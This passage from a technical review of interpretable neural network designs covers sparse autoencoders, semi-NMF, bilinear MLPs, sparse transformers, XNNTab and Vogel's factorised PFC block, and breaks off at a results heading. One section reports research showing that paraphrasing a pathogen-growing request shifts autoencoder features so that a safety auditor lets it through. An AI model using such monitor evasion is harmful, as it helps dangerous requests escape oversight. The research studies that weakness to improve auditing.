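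The last difficulty is the number of cases a reader would have to consider. For a single image, a relu network reduces exactly to one linear formula, because units that are off contribute nothing and the rest are linear. The same formula holds for other images with the same pattern of active units. But a layer with 300 units has $2^{300}$ possible patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and each can have its own formula.

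Trained networks probably use far less of this variety than they could. Boix-Adsera (2025) tested this in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, using MLP layers from three small transformer language models. He trained mixtures of experts to imitate individual layers. A mixture of experts is a collection of small MLPs, only a few of which run for each input. On activations from real text, the mixtures imitated the layers better than ordinary MLPs with the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared on random inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The simpler structure therefore seems to depend on the data, which makes it easy to miss from the weights alone.

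### An MLP that starts as nearest neighbours

One can also build a readable MLP directly. Vogel builds one that performs k-NN with cosine similarity. $W_x$ contains the stored examples and $W_y$ contains their labels, as for nearest neighbours. The MLP has no biases, and the stored inputs and the query are scaled to length 1, so each hidden unit computes the cosine similarity between the query and one stored example. The activation function keeps the $k$ largest similarities and applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.

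In the toy problem, the query (0.9, 0.2) has similarities of 0.98, 0.22 and 0.84 to the three stored images. With $k = 1$, the code is (1,0,0) and the prediction is "one lit". With $k = 2$, the code is (0.53, 0, 0.47), so the prediction is almost a tie. Each non-zero entry still corresponds to a particular stored image.

Training can destroy this interpretation. Suppose the query is a training example with the label "one lit" and $k$ is 2. A gradient step adds a small multiple of the query to the first column and subtracts the same amount from the third, which held the image (1,1). The third column's first pixel decreases more than its second, and after many such steps the column may contain negative values. The prediction improves, but the column no longer shows a training image. An ordinary MLP's loss contains no reconstruction error to penalise this change. Vogel writes only that the interpretation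 is "potentially lost", since training may leave some columns close to their initial values.

Alba and López-Rubio tried to measure where such prototypes end up. They trained tiny networks with one input and as many hidden units as training examples, using bell-shaped units that each have a centre on the input line. With 100 examples and ordinary training, about half the centres in a typical run lay outside the range of the inputs. Adding a penalty when several units responded to the same input, to encourage them to specialise, pushed all the centres outside that range but barely changed the fitting loss. A different loss, which pulled a centre towards each training input, made it easier to recover the training data from the weights, but only by 1% to 13%.

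This is weak evidence, because the networks had learned very little. The targets were random numbers between 0 and 1, which have a variance of 0.083, and with 30 or more examples the average fitting loss was between 0.084 and 0.091. Always predicting the average would have done about as well. The experiment does show that the fitting loss can depend very little on where the prototypes are.

### Decomposing a trained MLP

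If an MLP is already trained, one can leave its weights alone and look for readable parts in its activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a vector of activations $a$ from a much longer code:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}a + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A sparsity penalty keeps most entries of the code at zero. Researchers hope each entry will then stand for one feature, even when the original units mix several. To name a feature, they usually give another language model the texts that activate it most and ask for a description. A related network, the transcoder, has the same form but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

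Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use semi-NMF instead. They record an MLP's hidden activations for many words of text and put them in a matrix $A$ with one column per word. They then fit

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a group of hidden units that tend to be active together, and $Y$ records how strongly each group is present for each word. As before, semi-NMF on its own has many equally good solutions. Shafran and colleagues narrow these down by keeping only the largest entries in each column of $Z$. The labels come from $Y$, which shows which words each group helped to reconstruct. One group in Llama 3.1, an open language model, was active for forms of the word "resonate" and another for phrases about historical records.

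The network doesn't change, so its accuracy stays the same, but the descriptions of the groups need testing. In the first test, a language model described each group and wrote five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. Over three quarters of the groups were more similar to the activations on matching sentences than to those on neutral ones. The results were comparable to those of large published sparse autoencoders and better than those of autoencoders with the same number of features and the same training data.

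In the second test, steering, Shafran and colleagues gave the network the words "I think that", amplified one feature and let it continue the text. They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each, and a language model rated how well the text expressed the described concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF did better than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat a supervised method that had 72 example sentences for each concept and 72 neutral ones. Each feature's score came from its best combination of strength and direction, so the test shows what a feature can make the network do, which may differ from its role in ordinary text.

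A more specific experiment used the days of the week. In GPT-2, an older language model, some hidden units belonged to the groups for all seven days, and others to only one. Amplifying the shared units raised the scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units found only in the Monday group raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other six. The separation was not perfect, since Thursday's units also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the groups are related to days.

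Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups per layer and have not shown that the method scales to thousands. A person's ratings on 50 examples agreed well with the language model's (rank correlation 0.8).

### What a replacement network can establish

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder stands in for part of the original model, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies to it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies how badly these stand-ins can fail. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features that a safety auditor would recognise as dangerous. When the request is paraphrased, the strongest features concern workplace culture instead, and the auditor lets it through.

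To find out how common this is, Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after paraphrasing. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left an average overlap of 0.37, or about 11 of the 20 features shared. Rephrasing the whole sentence left an overlap of 0.13. The overlaps were higher for the autoencoder for Gemma 2, a newer model, at 0.78 and 0.54.

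These figures do not show whether the autoencoder or the model is at fault, because the model's own computation may change too. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements. So Ladner and Althoff also measured how much the stand-in's output can differ from that of the part it replaces. They considered a continuous region around the activations that a set of paraphrases produces. Searching this region for inputs that make the outputs differ widely gives a lower bound on the largest difference. Formal verification gives an upper bound, which the difference provably never exceeds. In GPT-2, both bounds rose towards the later layers, so the large errors there are not just a result of cautious verification.

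Retraining the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to reduce the worst case lowered the upper bound by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to about 14. But verification could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would remain among the strongest for every input in the region. Since the retrained autoencoder matched the layer much more closely, Ladner and Althoff think the remaining instability comes mostly from GPT-2.

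Verification can show that a stand-in computes nearly the same output as one layer for inputs close to a given text, but it can't yet do this for a whole language model. It also doesn't show that the features have the right names, or that the stand-in has a feature for everything an auditor cares about. Automated naming needs particular caution because Ladner and Althoff cite research in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those trained on real models. For this reason, the interventions in Shafran and colleagues' study are better evidence than the match between groups and descriptions.

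### Replacing the activation function

The other option is to change the MLP before training. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove the activation function and multiply two linear layers together instead:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx), \qquad \hat{y} = P\,g(x)$$

Every score is then a weighted sum of products of two input features. One can collect the weights for a class into a symmetric matrix $Q$ and write the score as

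$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (q_i^\top x)^2$$

where the $q_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$ and the $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has the same shape as the input, so for images one can display it as a picture. Its eigenvalue says whether a match counts for or against the class, and how much. The formula is exact for every input, with no patterns of active and inactive units to consider. It also removes some of the ambiguity in the weights, because two bilinear layers that compute the same score always have the same $Q$.

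For the toy problem, a bilinear layer can detect "both lit" by multiplying the pixels. The decomposition is

$$x_1x_2 = \left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}\right)^2$$

The first term measures total brightness, and the second measures the difference between the pixels. For the image (1,0), both are 0.25 and cancel out. A reader therefore still has to consider terms that offset each other, but can list all of them in order of importance.

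In language modelling, bilinear layers achieved the same loss as conventional ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. On MNIST, the most important eigenvectors for a digit corresponded to particular strokes, such as the horizontal bar at the top of a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important eigenvector was similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9.

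The most convincing test uses a task with a known answer. Someone had trained an image classifier to follow a secret rule, answering "true" if a digit resembled one particular image of a 1 or its negative. Others had needed several methods, a hint and access to the data to work out the rule. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its largest eigenvector showed the secret image. They could also tell when a network had overfitted, because its eigenvectors concentrated on a few pixels near the edge of the image. They used only the weights to design a pattern for those pixels that made the network misclassify digits.

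The method is less complete for deep networks because it needs an output direction with a known meaning, such as the score for a digit, and directions in the inner layers of a language model aren't labelled. Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders, which brings back the problems of replacement networks. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a feature that becomes active on a word such as "not" when other features are raising the scores of negative next words, and that raises the scores of positive words instead. Two eigenvectors reproduced its activation with a correlation of 0.66. They acknowledge picking this example by hand. The eigenvectors of $Q$ must also be at right angles, which real features need not be.

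### Removing most of the weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept the transformer's usual layers but removed most of the connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections is less able to mix unrelated features, and a reader has fewer connections to follow.

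They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could still do it after they replaced every other unit's activation with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss.

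The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 units and nine connections. Early in the network, one unit detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the position where the quotation must close. The model still did the task when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. Removing a task's circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact generally damaged performance severely.

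For another task, Gao and colleagues used their interpretation to predict a mistake. The model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and its circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If this account is right, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. A correct prediction about untested inputs is stronger evidence than a plausible description, because a wrong account would probably not have produced it.

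Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. They don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes it easier to read but less accurate. Interpreting three circuits took about a day each, even though they were chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, some units still responded to several concepts.

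*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights in these models can be explained, as well as whole circuits. It tests Gao and colleagues' coding model and a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, with another dense language model as a control. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. This suggests that one can sometimes read the weights without first choosing a task, although it does not make training more efficient.

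### Predicting from a sparse dictionary

XNNTab uses a sparse autoencoder inside the classifier instead of as a separate explanation. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, designed it for tables of data and train it as follows:

1. They train an ordinary MLP to predict the labels.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. They freeze both networks and retrain the final classification layer to work from the reconstructions.
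4. They multiply the autoencoder's output matrix by the classification matrix, which gives each dictionary feature a direct weight for each class.

The last step is possible because both operations are linear. A prediction is then a weighted sum of dictionary features, so an explanation can list each feature's exact contribution.

To describe a feature, Elhadri and colleagues take the training rows that activate it strongly and search for a simple rule that covers as many of them as possible without covering any others. In Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, one such rule is "unmarried, fewer than 13 on the education scale, and capital gains of at most 8,028".

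The table shows macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and then averages over the classes. XGBoost is a leading tree-based method and, like the MLP, is not readable.

| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | MLP | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Churn | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
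| Credit | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Car | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab was almost as accurate as the MLP and usually more accurate than the readable baselines. This is not very surprising, because XNNTab keeps the MLP up to its last hidden layer, and only the part after that layer is readable.

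The evidence only partly supports Elhadri and colleagues' claim that the model is fully interpretable. The dictionary features meet Madsen and colleagues' nativeness condition, since the model computes its prediction from them, but the rules are post-hoc descriptions that take no part in the computation. They often cover only some of the rows they are supposed to explain. The rule quoted above covers 76% of the rows that strongly activate its feature. Another, for women aged 18 or under who work at most 24.5 hours a week, covers 24%. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no rule, although the model still uses them.

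Explanations can also be long because a prediction may use many features. The average prediction uses about three on Spambase, but 29 on Adult and 115 on Covertype. Elhadri and colleagues note in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), that several of the Adult rules are redundant, and they suggest pruning them. Requiring a higher activation before a row counts as an example made the rules cover a larger share of their rows on Adult, but left more features without a rule.

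XNNTab's dictionary reconstructs the MLP's hidden activations rather than the original row of data. A reader can therefore check how well the code represents the hidden layer, but cannot compare the reconstruction with the original row, as they could with NMF.

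## Building a factorised block that trains like a neural network layer

Vogel's proposed PFC block finds its code by factorising the input directly, whereas XNNTab has an MLP in front of its readable part. Backpropagation can still adjust the parts in the PFC block to improve the predictions.

The alternating updates usually used to fit NMF don't allow this. *Neural Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Hierarchical Multilayer Topic Modeling* (2023) points out that each matrix is alternately the independent and the dependent variable. In a neural network, the weights are always independent and the activations are computed from them, so it is fairly simple to compute how the loss depends on each weight. The PFC block restores this order by treating the code as a function of the input and the weights, $h = f(x, W_x)$, which the search for the code evaluates slowly.

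### Inference as a stack of layers

The block uses the coupled factorisation from Positive Factor Networks, with the label rows above the input rows. It processes an input as follows:

1. It hides the label rows, so that only $x$ and $W_x$ determine the code.
2. It sets every entry of $h$ to zero.
3. It repeats the projected-gradient update for the code $K$ times:
$$h \leftarrow \text{relu}\bigl(h - \eta\, W_x^\top (W_x h - x)\bigr)$$
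4. It multiplies the final code by $W_y$ to get the prediction and by $W_x$ to get the reconstruction.

The difference $W_x h - x$ shows where the current reconstruction is too bright or too dark. Multiplying it by $W_x^\top$ gives how much each basis vector overlaps with those errors. Entries of $h$ rise if their basis vectors would fill a gap and fall if they would add to an excess, and relu keeps them from going below zero.

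One repetition consists of matrix multiplications, additions and a relu, so backpropagation can pass through it as it does through any other layer. Unrolling treats the $K$ repetitions as $K$ layers that share the same weights and each receive the original input.

The sharing matters for readability because the same columns in the PFC block steer the search for a code and rebuild the input, so a reader can look up what each code entry refers to. *Deep Unfolding* (2014), an early work on unrolling, also applied the idea to NMF, to separate sounds. It gave each unrolled layer its own weights. This makes the network more powerful, but the layers no longer search for a code in terms of a single set of parts.

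During training too, the block computes its codes without the labels, which it uses only for the loss. This avoids the problem with joint factorisation, where the readout learned from codes that had already been fitted to the labels.

### The toy problem, one step at a time

Suppose the columns of $W_x$ are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The row of $W_y$ for "one lit" is (1,1,0) and the row for "both lit" is (0,0,2). The step size $\eta$ is 1/3.

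For the image (1,1), the code starts at zero, so the reconstruction is black and the error is (−1,−1). Its overlaps with the three columns are −1, −1 and −2, and one step gives the code (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The reconstruction is then exactly (1,1), so further steps change nothing. "One lit" scores 0.67 and "both lit" scores 1.33, so the block correctly predicts "both lit".

The image (1,0) takes longer:

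| Step | Code | "One lit" | "Both lit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0.44, 0, 0.33) | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0, 0.30) | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 4 | (0.58, 0, 0.26) | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 10 | (0.81, 0, 0.11) | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The column (1,1) overlaps with the lit pixel, so it enters the code in the first step. The search then has to remove it because it also lights a pixel that should be dark. The prediction is wrong for the first three steps and right from the fourth. The code approaches (1,0,0), the only code that reproduces this image exactly.

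More steps can therefore improve accuracy, and the user can decide how many to run after training. Vogel also suggests varying the number between inputs and treating slow convergence as a sign that an input is difficult. That sign may be unreliable, because the speed also depends on how the basis vectors overlap. In the toy problem, the image (1,1) converges at once and (1,0) slowly, although neither is harder to classify.

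The code is less trustworthy for (1,1) than for the other image because, as with joint factorisation, (1,1) has several exact codes, including (0,0,1) and (1,1,0). The search returns (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) because, starting from zero, it finds the exact code with the smallest sum of squares. This mixture is therefore not evidence that the image is mostly the "both" pattern with a little of each single pixel. If the same update started from (1,1,0), it would stay there, because the reconstruction is already perfect, and the label would be wrong. The code that the multiplicative update found earlier, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), would give both labels a score of 1.

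A good reconstruction does not confirm that the code is the only possible description. The search procedure is therefore part of the trained model, and replacing it with another NMF solver can change the predictions without making any reconstruction worse.

### One training step

Each training step runs the forward pass on a batch of examples and adds the prediction loss to the reconstruction loss. It then backpropagates through every repetition, updates both weight matrices with an ordinary optimiser and sets any negative weights to zero.

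The toy problem shows all of this with a single repetition and the image (1,0). The scores are 0.33 and 0.67 instead of the target 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is (0.67, 0.33) instead of (1,0). If each loss is half the summed squared error, the gradient is (−0.44, 0.11) for the first column of $W_x$, zero for the unused second column and (0.33, 0.11) for the third.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first column moves from (1, 0) to (1.04, −0.01), and clipping changes this to (1.04, 0). The third column moves from (1, 1) to (0.97, 0.99). In the readout, the first column's weight for "one lit" rises to 1.02, and the third column's weight for "both lit" falls to 1.98. A single repetition now gives slightly better scores of 0.36 and 0.64.

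Training can thus compensate for a short search by changing the parts. This makes the third column match the image (1,1) slightly less closely, although other images in a real batch would counteract the shift.

The reconstruction loss plays a simpler role once the search has converged. At that point, no small change to a non-zero code entry can reduce the reconstruction error, so nothing useful flows back through the repetitions from this loss. It changes $W_x$ only directly, by

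$$W_x \leftarrow W_x - \eta_W\,(W_x h - x)\,h^\top$$

which is the ordinary NMF learning step. Only the prediction loss needs the unrolled computation. A converged PFC block therefore learns its parts as NMF would, plus a correction for each part's effect on the labels.

### Choosing the settings

The number of columns in $W_x$ corresponds to the number of hidden units in an MLP. Vogel used 300, 2,000 and 5,000 columns for images. For MNIST, a block with 300 columns has 238,200 weights. An MLP with 300 hidden units has the same number, plus 310 biases. Because the code stays inside the block, one can add or remove columns later without changing the layers around it. But with more columns than input features, it is easier for several codes to fit equally well, as (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) did with two pixels. Both of Vogel's larger sizes exceed MNIST's 784 input pixels. The weights can start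 as random numbers between 0 and 0.01, or as copies of training examples.

The safe step size given earlier depends on the largest eigenvalue of $W_x^\top W_x$, which is 3 in the toy problem, so $\eta$ was 1/3. A fixed step size might become unsafe during training because the weights change. Vogel estimates the largest eigenvalue with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales it. The vector's growth per multiplication approaches this eigenvalue.

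Even with a good step size, the search can be slow when active columns overlap. For the image (1,0), the remaining error in the code eventually shrinks by only about 13% per step, because (1,0) and (1,1) share a pixel. Vogel therefore accelerates the search with a version of FISTA, the Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm that Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009. Each update starts from a point $z$ that lies beyond the latest code, in the direction of its last change:

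$$h_{k+1} = \text{relu}\bigl(z_k - \eta\, W_x^\top(W_x z_k - x)\bigr)$$

$$t_{k+1} = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4t_k^2}}{2}, \qquad z_{k+1} = h_{k+1} + \frac{t_k-1}{t_{k+1}}\,(h_{k+1}-h_k)$$

Here $t_1 = 1$ and $z_1$ is the starting code. The factor in front of the last change starts at 0, rises to 0.28, 0.43 and 0.53, and approaches 1. For the image (1,0), the accelerated search also needs four steps to get the label right, but after ten steps it has almost reached (1,0,0), while the plain search is still at (0.81, 0, 0.11). The original FISTA also shrinks every entry by a fixed amount to make the code sparse. Vogel leaves this out and keeps only the relu.

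As a safeguard, if the largest entry of the code exceeds the largest value in the input, he scales the whole code down so that the two match. This keeps the codes from growing out of control during the search, and he found he did not need to normalise the weights as well. But the cap can prevent an exact reconstruction. For example, if the input is one pixel of brightness 1 and the basis vector is 0.5, the exact code is 2, but the cap limits the code to 1 and the reconstruction to 0.5. When a reconstruction is poor, it is worth checking whether the cap caused it.

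The semi-NMF version does not clip negative weights, and it initialises its weights between −0.01 and 0.01. It keeps the ReLU, so the code is still non-negative.

The weights on the two losses determine how much the parts are trained to predict the labels and how much to reconstruct the input. Vogel mostly weights the losses equally. If each loss is averaged over its own entries, as mean squared error usually is, equal weights make each of the ten label entries on MNIST count as much as about 78 pixels. One can also leave out the reconstruction loss. The block then still searches for the code that best reconstructs the input from the available parts, but training no longer adjusts the parts to improve that reconstruction.

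Vogel did not systematically test how many repetitions the block needs. He used 100 per time step in one recurrent model and ten in another to save computation, after one experiment in which 50 to 100 repetitions gave only slightly better accuracy. Validation accuracy is worth measuring at several values of $K$ after training, though it will not necessarily keep rising with $K$, because $W_y$ was trained on the codes that the training value produces.

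### What the block costs and what it cannot separate

An MLP uses $W_x$ once per image, while each repetition in a PFC block uses it twice. On MNIST with 300 columns, a hundred repetitions therefore take 47 million multiplications per image, 200 times as many as the MLP's first layer. When there are few columns, computing $W_x^\top W_x$ once per batch saves time, and here it reduces each repetition to 90,000 multiplications per image.

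Training also takes more memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results. A hundred repetitions produce 30,000 code values per image, compared with 300 hidden activations in the MLP. Vogel therefore recommends the block where readability, a parts-based model or learning from changing data justifies the extra resources, rather than as a general replacement for the MLP.

The block also inherits NMF's restriction to non-negative inputs, unless one accepts the less readable parts of semi-NMF.

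Neither version can separate classes by brightness alone, even if the search stops early. Suppose we multiply an input by a positive number $c$. The codes for the original and scaled inputs both start at zero. If the scaled input's code is $c$ times the original's at one step, it is also $c$ times the original's at the next, because every term in the update scales by $c$ and $\text{relu}(ca) = c\,\text{relu}(a)$. The scores therefore scale by $c$ too, and neither FISTA nor the cap changes this. So no choice of weights can make the block put the images (1,1) and (0.5,0.5) in different classes. A completely dark image scores zero for every class.

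Appending a constant 1 to every input might fix this, though Vogel does not test it. The two images would become (1,1,1) and (0.5,0.5,1), which are not multiples of each other, so different basis vectors could match them. However, the reader would have to interpret parts that include an artificial feature.

For sound, scaling can be an advantage, because a louder recording of an instrument is still a recording of the same instrument. Vogel also suggests that NMF-based models can potentially satisfy superposition in the signal-processing sense, where the output for a mixture is the sum of the outputs for its sources. (This is unrelated to superposition in hidden units.) The toy block satisfies the scaling rule but not superposition. The converged scores for (1,0) and (0,1) are both (1,0), which add up to (2,0), while the scores for (1,1) are (0.67, 1.33). The block can classify all three images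 correctly only because superposition fails. If it held, the scores for (1,1) would be (2,0), and "one lit" would win for that image too.

### Cheaper gradients

The simplest way to save memory is to run most of the repetitions without storing anything and backpropagate only through the last few. Vogel tried this and found that it sometimes improved efficiency and sometimes reduced accuracy.

Nouri, Rotermund and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaving cortex-analog mixing improves deep non-negative matrix factorization networks*, go further and use only one step. Their layers infer the code with multiplicative updates for the KL divergence:

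$$h_i \leftarrow h_i \sum_s \frac{W_{si}\,x_s}{R_s}, \qquad R_s = \sum_j W_{sj}h_j$$

Here $R_s$ is the reconstruction of input feature $s$, and each basis vector sums to 1. A forward pass repeats this between 15 and 100 times. For the backward pass, Nouri and colleagues take the final code as given and compute how one further update would respond to a small change in the input:

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_s} \approx \frac{h_i W_{si}}{R_s}$$

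The right-hand side is the share of feature $s$'s reconstruction that comes from part $i$. The error signal for an input feature is the average of the error signals for the code entries, weighted by these shares. A similar formula gives the gradient for $W$. Neither formula uses the earlier codes, so memory use does not grow with the number of repetitions.

In a comparison on image classification, this backward pass was about 29 times faster than backpropagation through all the repetitions. It needed no more memory than an ordinary convolutional network's backward pass, and classification accuracy was comparable. The saving in total training time is smaller because the forward pass still has to run every repetition.

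Nouri and colleagues also avoid clipping. Their optimiser changes an unrestricted matrix $U$, and the layer computes $W$ by taking the absolute values of $U$ and dividing each column by its sum. The weights therefore satisfy the constraints after every update.

The one-step rule comes from *Back-Propagation Learning in Deep Spike-By-Spike Networks* (Rotermund and Pawelzik, 2019). Units in those networks exchange discrete spikes, as neurons do, and each spike changes the code slightly. The original rule propagates the error back through time as well as through the layers, so it uses older codes for layers further from the output. Nouri and colleagues use the final code in every layer, which makes sense if the codes have stopped changing.

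The paper describes using the final codes as provably sufficient, but this still only approximates the exact derivative. Suppose the basis vectors are (1,0) and (0.5,0.5) and the input is (0.75,0.25), whose exact code is (0.5,0.5). If the second pixel brightens by 0.01, the exact code becomes (0.49,0.52). One further update from the old code gives (0.50,0.51), which raises the second entry by half the right amount and leaves the first unchanged. The first entry would fall only after more updates.

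The exact derivative is available without storing the repetitions, through implicit differentiation. The idea is to differentiate the condition that the converged code satisfies instead of the steps that led to it. For the PFC block's update, let $W_\Lambda$ contain the columns with non-zero code entries. Convergence means that

$$W_\Lambda^\top (W_\Lambda h_\Lambda - x) = 0$$

If $x$ changes slightly and the same columns stay in use, then

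$$\frac{\partial h_\Lambda}{\partial x} = G^{-1} W_\Lambda^\top, \qquad G = W_\Lambda^\top W_\Lambda$$

Mairal and colleagues' gradient for supervised dictionaries, described earlier, uses the same argument with penalties added. Backpropagating through only the last $m$ repetitions at a converged code gives instead

$$\eta \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} (I - \eta G)^j\, W_\Lambda^\top$$

With $m = 1$, this is the one-step gradient $\eta W_\Lambda^\top$. If $G$ is invertible, the sum approaches the implicit gradient as $m$ grows. So the one-step rule, Vogel's partial unrolling and implicit differentiation differ only in the size of $m$.

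These formulas also help explain why a single step can be enough. Let $g$ be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the non-zero code entries. The exact gradient for the input is $W_\Lambda G^{-1}g$ and the one-step version is $\eta W_\Lambda g$. Their dot product is $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, which is positive unless $g$ is zero, so a small step against the approximate gradient lowers the loss for that example. The same is true of the gradient for $W_x$. However, this does not guarantee that a step will lower the loss on a whole batch, where different examples use different columns.

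Implicit differentiation has two requirements that unrolling does not. First, the search must have converged, or the gradient will be for a code the model did not use. Ten repetitions may not be enough. Second, $G$ must be invertible. This fails for the toy image (1,1), whose code uses three columns to describe two pixels, so the exact code is not unique and the derivative is undefined. Adding a small penalty on the squared code entries makes the code unique, as it did for Mairal and colleagues. Unrolling does not need this penalty because it differentiates the code that the procedure produced.

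### Two blocks in a row

A block that can replace an MLP must also work in combination with others. Vogel's simplest test is a residual network, a design in which a connection carries a layer's input past the layer. The first block receives the image $x$ and outputs $y_1$, which has the same size as the image. The second receives

$$x_2 = \text{relu}(x - y_1)$$

and outputs the class scores. If the image is (1, 0.3) and the first block outputs (0.8, 0.5), the second block receives (0.2, 0). It therefore sees only the brightness that the first block left over. The relu keeps its input non-negative, as NMF requires, but also hides the fact that the first block overshot on the second pixel.

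Training applies prediction and reconstruction losses to both blocks. Because the whole chain is differentiable, the labels also influence the first block's parts through the second block. With equal numbers of columns, the network has about three times as many weights as a single block, rather than twice as many as Vogel describes, because the first block needs 784 output rows for MNIST instead of ten.

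Adding a second block doesn't help with brightness. If $x$ doubles, $y_1$ doubles, so $x_2$ and the final scores double as well.

Readability is also harder to judge in the second block. Its parts still have the shape of an image, but they describe what remains after a subtraction, so a reader has to know what the first block usually removes to interpret them.

### A recurrent network as one factorisation

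A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. In the standard version, the state and output at step $k$ are

$$h_k = \sigma(W_h^\top h_{k-1} + W_x^\top x_k + b), \qquad y_k = W_y h_k + c$$

This is an MLP whose input is the previous state stacked on the current element. Replacing the MLP with a PFC block removes the biases and the activation function and reverses the direction of the first equation. The previous state and the current element become things to reconstruct from the new state. At each step, one code describes three vectors at once:

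$$W_y h_k \approx y_k, \qquad W_h h_k \approx h_{k-1}, \qquad W_x h_k \approx x_k$$

Stacking the three parts with the output on top, and placing the steps side by side, gives a single factorisation $V \approx WH$ for the whole sequence. Each state appears in $H$ as the code for its own step and in $V$ as part of the input for the next step, so $W_h$ must be square, with one row and one column for each entry of the state.

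One can read each column as a rule that links a previous state and a current element to an output. Suppose the sequence A, A, B repeats forever and the task is to predict the next element. The element alone is not enough, because A can precede either A or B. Three columns solve the problem:

| Column | Previous state | Current element | Predicted next element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | column 3 active | A | A |
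| 2 | column 1 active | A | B |
| 3 | column 2 active | B | A |

If column 1 was active at the last step and the current element is A, only column 2 reconstructs both exactly. The new state is therefore (0,1,0) and the prediction is B. At the next step, this state and the element B activate column 3. When the outcome was hidden, Vogel's earlier networks could not distinguish two rules that started from the same visible state, but here the previous state can tell them apart.

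To make a prediction, the network hides the output rows and infers the state for the first element. It copies that state into the input for the second element, infers the next state, and so on. One could instead update all the states at once, but information would then move forward by only one element per update, so in a long sequence many of the early updates to states near the end would be wasted.

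Training adds the losses for the three groups of rows, each with its own weight:

$$\lambda_y \lVert Y - W_yH\rVert^2 + \lambda_h \lVert H_{\text{prev}} - W_hH\rVert^2 + \lambda_x \lVert X - W_xH\rVert^2$$

Here $H_{\text{prev}}$ contains the states shifted by one step. Backpropagation passes through the repetitions within each step and also from step to step (backpropagation through time). Vogel describes the result as a recurrent network within a recurrent network. An MNIST image presented as 28 columns of pixels, with ten repetitions per column, takes 280 sequential repetitions.

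Vogel also trained the network without backpropagation, by alternating NMF updates of the weights and the states and copying the states into place after each inference update. This worked on some simple sequences but generally failed on more complex tasks. A third option keeps backpropagation within each step but blocks it between steps. A state then gets no gradient from later errors, although it still affects later predictions.

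## Accuracy on small image, sound and sequence datasets

A PFC block takes the same inputs as an MLP and trains by the same method, so one can replace an MLP with a block of equal size and compare their accuracy. Vogel made this comparison on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then tried a two-block network and recurrent versions on sequences and music.

### One block against one hidden layer

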